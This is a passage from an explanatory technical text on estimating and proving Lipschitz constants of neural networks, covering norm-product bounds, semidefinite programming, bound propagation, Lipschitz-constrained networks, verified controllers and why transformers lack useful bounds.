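They also explain why L may be very large or may not exist. If the model samples each token according to its probabilities, the unsafe rate changes smoothly with the weights as long as the probabilities do, but L may be very large. If the model always picks the most likely token, a tiny change in the weights can switch one token and change the rest of the response. The unsafe rate then jumps, so no finite L exists.

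Estimating L by sampling would be difficult even where L is finite, because measurements of the unsafe rate are noisy. Latif and colleagues ran one model twice with identical weights and settings, always picking the most likely token. The judge labelled 3.9% of responses unsafe in one run and 3.0% in the other, and only 63% of the responses were identical. Differences of this size would make any slope estimated from small weight changes unreliable.

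The unsafe rate also depends on how people run the model. In the same study, Qwen3 models could answer directly or reason first, using the same weights in both modes. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the judge found 31.7% of direct answers unsafe and 40.8% of those that followed reasoning. A gate based on distance in weight space would accept a switch between modes whatever the gate's radius, because the distance is zero.

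## When can the constant be proved instead?

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute an upper bound on L without sampling, but it is hard to compute a usefully small one in a reasonable time. When such a bound is available, it replaces the estimate, so the guarantee no longer depends on the estimate being correct.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and the matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in the input. ReLU and most other activation functions never enlarge a change. The product of the layers' norms is therefore an upper bound on L for the whole network.

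This product can be far too large even with two layers. Take

g(x, y) = max(0, 100x) + 100 · max(0, y).

The first layer multiplies x by 100 and leaves y alone, so its norm is 100. The second adds the first hidden value to 100 times the second, so its norm is also about 100, and the product is about 10,000. But the steepest gradient of g is (100, 100), whose length is about 141. The product is 71 times too large because the first layer stretches only x and the second stretches only y, so no change in the input is stretched by 100 twice. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be 0.001 instead of 0.07.

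In a deep network these errors multiply. An excess factor of 2 per layer becomes a factor of about a billion after 30 layers. For ResNet-110, the product of the layer bounds is 2.3 × 10¹⁰, while the steepest observed slope is 235. When Delattre and colleagues trained the same architecture with a little noise (σ = 0.12), the steepest slope they found fell to 27, but the product rose to 10¹². The network trained with noise was probably smoother, but the product bound makes it look more sensitive.

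In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) reduce the product by weighting each hidden unit by how much it affects the layers after it. They measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes, so L is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. In the example above, this makes L 100, while the product is still 10,000. Their method works backwards from the output and gives the first hidden unit a weight of 1/100 and the second a weight of 1. These weights reduce the first layer's norm from 100 to 1 and the product to 100, which equals L.

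A second refinement uses the fact that max(0, v) = v/2 + |v|/2, so half of each ReLU is linear. For the linear half, one can multiply neighbouring weight matrices before taking the norm, which lets positive and negative effects cancel. Badings and colleagues illustrate both refinements with a network equivalent to

g(x, y) = max(0, 4x − y) + 2 · max(0, y − x).

The plain product is 10, either refinement alone gives 6, and the two together give 4. But with the second refinement, the number of terms doubles at every layer. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*'s tests, a method based on it could not finish a 20-layer network in ten minutes.

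### Semidefinite programming

A tighter bound comes from treating all the layers together. Take any two inputs and let Δx be the difference between them and Δg the difference between the outputs. For hidden unit i, let Δvᵢ be the difference before the ReLU and Δzᵢ the difference after it. Δzᵢ is either zero or has the same sign as Δvᵢ, and it is never larger in size, so Δzᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δvᵢ) ≤ 0. Now suppose there are non-negative multipliers λᵢ such that

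L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δg‖² + Σ λᵢ · Δzᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δvᵢ) ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and the Δzᵢ. The sum is never positive, so ‖Δg‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖ follows. The left-hand side is quadratic in the differences, so the condition says that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. A semidefinite program is an optimisation problem with a constraint of this kind, and here it looks for the multipliers that allow the smallest L.

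In the first example, the multipliers 4 and 40,000 give L = 141 in Euclidean distance, which is the exact value. A version that needs less computation uses a single multiplier for each layer, and its best bound here is about 5,050.

Any multipliers that satisfy the inequality prove a sound bound, though it may be loose if they aren't optimal. However, solvers work with finite precision and sometimes return multipliers that slightly violate the inequality. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* therefore checks the matrix condition after each solution and switches to a simpler method if the check fails.

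The matrix grows with the network, and solving for all the layers at once soon becomes too slow. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* instead solves a sequence of small optimisation problems, each involving two consecutive layers. Each problem passes the next one a matrix that summarises the earlier layers. The running time grows in proportion to the network's depth.

It also makes the bound local. Given a ball around an input, the method bounds how far each unit's value can move from its value at the centre, and uses this to narrow the range of slopes the unit can have, which gives a smaller L. For example, the slope of a tanh unit is between 0 and 1 in general, but if its input stays between 2 and 3, the slope is between 0.010 and 0.071.

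The paper tested the method on random networks with five inputs, 30 to 70 layers and 60 to 120 units per layer, with a one-hour limit. The standard semidefinite program for the whole network exceeded the limit. Splitting the network into ten-layer blocks and multiplying their constants made the computation feasible, but in one case the result was over 10⁹ times larger than the new method's bound. The gap is partly because the new bound covers only inputs within 1 of a chosen point, while the other covers all inputs. The fastest version of the new method replaces each small program with a formula and takes almost no time, but gives a looser bound.

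On a trained MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, the gain was much smaller. The average certified radius at 20 inputs was 6.14 times the radius from the product of norms. The product for this network is only 236, because errors multiply over fewer layers in a shallow network.

### Bound propagation and exact search

Bound propagation takes a region of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's value. It can be applied to Badings and colleagues' example near the point (1, 2), with changes to x and y whose absolute values add up to at most 0.2. At (1, 2), 4x − y is 2 and can change by at most 0.8, while y − x is 1 and can change by at most 0.2. Both stay positive, so both ReLUs stay on and the network is linear throughout the region, with gradient (2, 1). Badings and colleagues measure distance by the same sum of absolute changes, so the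 local constant is 2.

If a unit can switch on or off within the region, the method has to allow for any slope from 0 to 1, so the bound gets looser as the region grows. Simple ranges also don't capture how quantities depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, subtracting the range of x from itself gives −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0. Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by bounding each unit between two linear functions of the inputs instead of two numbers.

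Exact search for a ReLU network goes through the combinations of active units. The example has four:

| First unit | Second unit | Gradient | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (2, 1) | 2 |
| on | off | (4, −1) | 4 |
| off | on | (−2, 2) | 2 |
| off | off | (0, 0) | 0 |

Each combination occurs for some input, so the global constant is exactly 4, which matches the bound from the two refinements. For larger networks, an integer-programming solver treats each unit as a switch and discards whole groups of combinations once it has proved that none gives a steeper slope than the steepest found so far. The solver that exposed CLEVER's errors handled 60 to 70 hidden units this way, although 70 units have about 10²¹ combinations. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

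### Networks built to have a known constant

Engineers can choose weight matrices whose norms are all 1, instead of bounding the constant of a finished network. The product of the norms is then also 1, however deep the network is. In an October 2026 review of ten years of such networks, Brau and colleagues describe several ways to build them.

The oldest method adds a penalty during training that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths. The matrices only get close to orthogonal, and small excesses compound, so a network of thirty layers that each have a norm of 1.01 can have a constant as high as 1.35. A stricter method trains unconstrained parameters θ and computes each weight matrix from them by a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. For two-by-two matrices, the result is a rotation. Other methods change the training algorithm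 so that each step goes from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Some networks divide each matrix by its computed norm. If power iteration stops early, it underestimates that norm, as in the compression bounds, so the divided matrix still has a norm above 1. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

A known constant gives a valid radius, but the radius may be too small to be useful if the margins are tiny. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins. One common loss function penalises every example whose margin is below √2 · ε, where ε is the desired radius, so a radius of 0.5 requires a margin of 0.71.

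In principle, a classifier can satisfy the constraint without losing accuracy. For a two-class classifier, one can replace the score with the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The predictions stay the same, the constant is 1, and the certified radius equals the true safe distance. Theorems also show that suitable architectures with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant, but whether this holds for several outputs is an open question.

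In practice, proving the constant has drawbacks that grow with the certified radius. Brau and colleagues note that training settings which favour large radii lower ordinary accuracy more. In Zhang and colleagues' detector tests, more than half of the clean inputs to a network with L ≤ 1 had margins too small for a certificate at radius 0.5. More training data helps, but slowly. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set adds about 5% to the share of images that a network classifies correctly and certifies, so a gain of 20% would take about 16 times as much data.

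Brau and colleagues conclude that these networks provide certificates with the least computation currently known, a single evaluation of the network, compared with thousands for randomized smoothing.

### Controllers checked without samples

Proved constants can also replace sampled ones in the grid argument for controllers. Badings and colleagues do this for certificates like Kong and colleagues', which tend to decrease as the system moves. To prove a success probability of 99.9999%, such a certificate has to rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. A function that steep has a huge Lipschitz constant, so the grid has to be very fine. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. With this change and their tighter bounds on the constants, they verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

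Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, don't need a single constant for the whole region. Their barrier function B is a neural network that should be negative at every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least zero, some permitted control must keep B from falling faster than a rate equal to B itself, so that B cannot drop below zero. They prove this as follows:

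1. Divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions.
2. On each simplex, compute linear upper and lower bounds on B and its gradient by bound propagation.
3. Replace the equations of motion with a linear approximation, and bound the remainder using their second derivatives.
4. Combine these into a linear lower bound on the safety condition. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough.
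5. If the lower bound is too weak, use the upper bounds to look for a definite violation. If there is none, split the simplex along its longest edge and try again.

Step 4 involves products, such as a gradient entry times a velocity. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, so ab is at least a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀. Substituting the linear bounds on a and b makes this expression linear in the state.

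Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six systems with two to four state variables, using an ordinary graphics card with 6 GB of memory. They compared it with dReal, a solver that handles the nonlinear inequalities directly. Each row below covers one system.

| Units in each hidden layer | Simplices examined | Time | Time for dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
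| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The method proved the condition over the whole state space in all six cases, so these guarantees have neither a violation level nor a confidence failure. The slowest case had one of the smallest networks but needed three million simplices, which suggests that the number of simplices can affect running time more than the size of the network does. The number of simplices is likely to grow quickly with the number of state variables.

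The proofs also rely on known equations of motion. When the equations are unknown, Vertovec and colleagues suggest bounding the motion with a Lipschitz constant, which would itself have to be proved.

### Between a lower and an upper bound

L must lie between a sampled slope and a proved upper bound, so the two are useful together. If a certificate needs L to be at most some threshold, a proved bound below that threshold makes the certificate valid without the estimate. If a sampled slope is above the threshold, the certificate fails. If the threshold lies between the two numbers, they aren't enough to determine whether the certificate is valid.

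Delattre and colleagues' figures for LiResNet trained with noise of 0.5 show how this works. The steepest slope they found was 4.8, and the product of norms was 6. Suppose both figures apply at an input with a margin of 0.9. The formula m / (√2 · L) then gives a radius of 0.106 for L = 6 and 0.133 for L = 4.8:

- A required radius of 0.10 is proved.
- A required radius of 0.12 is undecided.
- A required radius of 0.14 is out of reach for this certificate.

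The network may still be safe at 0.14, but this certificate cannot prove it.

For ResNet-110 trained without noise, the same margin gives radii of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 0.0027. Almost every requirement below 0.0027 is therefore undecided, and proving a radius larger than 3 × 10⁻¹¹ requires a tighter upper bound on the constant.

Shrinking the region can tighten the proved bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* includes a network with 30 layers of 128 units for which the product of norms is 3 × 10¹⁰. The gradient norm at the chosen input is 0.0015, which is a lower bound on L in any region around that input. As the radius of the region shrank from 5 to about 0.0003, the proved upper bound fell by many orders of magnitude and came close to 0.0015. The constant is therefore known almost exactly in the smallest regions, but a certificate based on it applies only within them.

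With a controller, one can instead make the grid fine enough for the upper bound. In the earlier grid example with a slack of 0.1, a proved bound of 14 requires a spacing of 0.007 instead of 0.01. The finer grid needs about twice as many tests in two dimensions and 35 times as many in ten.

### Models without a useful bound

Most large networks trained in the ordinary way, including ResNet-110, remain in the undecided range. The semidefinite method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* covers fully connected networks, and extending it to convolutional and residual networks is future work.

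Transformers are harder, because standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on the tokens. For example, if three tokens are the single numbers −T, 0 and T, and all the layer's parameters equal 1, a small change in the middle token changes its output by about (1 + 2T²)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 for T = 10 and 6,667 for T = 100, and it grows without limit as T increases.

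Restricting the inputs to a bounded region makes the constant finite but not necessarily small. The locally certified bounds for single TinyLlama blocks were in the hundreds of thousands, and the formula offered for GPT-2 is not an established upper bound. Researchers have designed versions of attention with a finite constant, but for one of them the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification.
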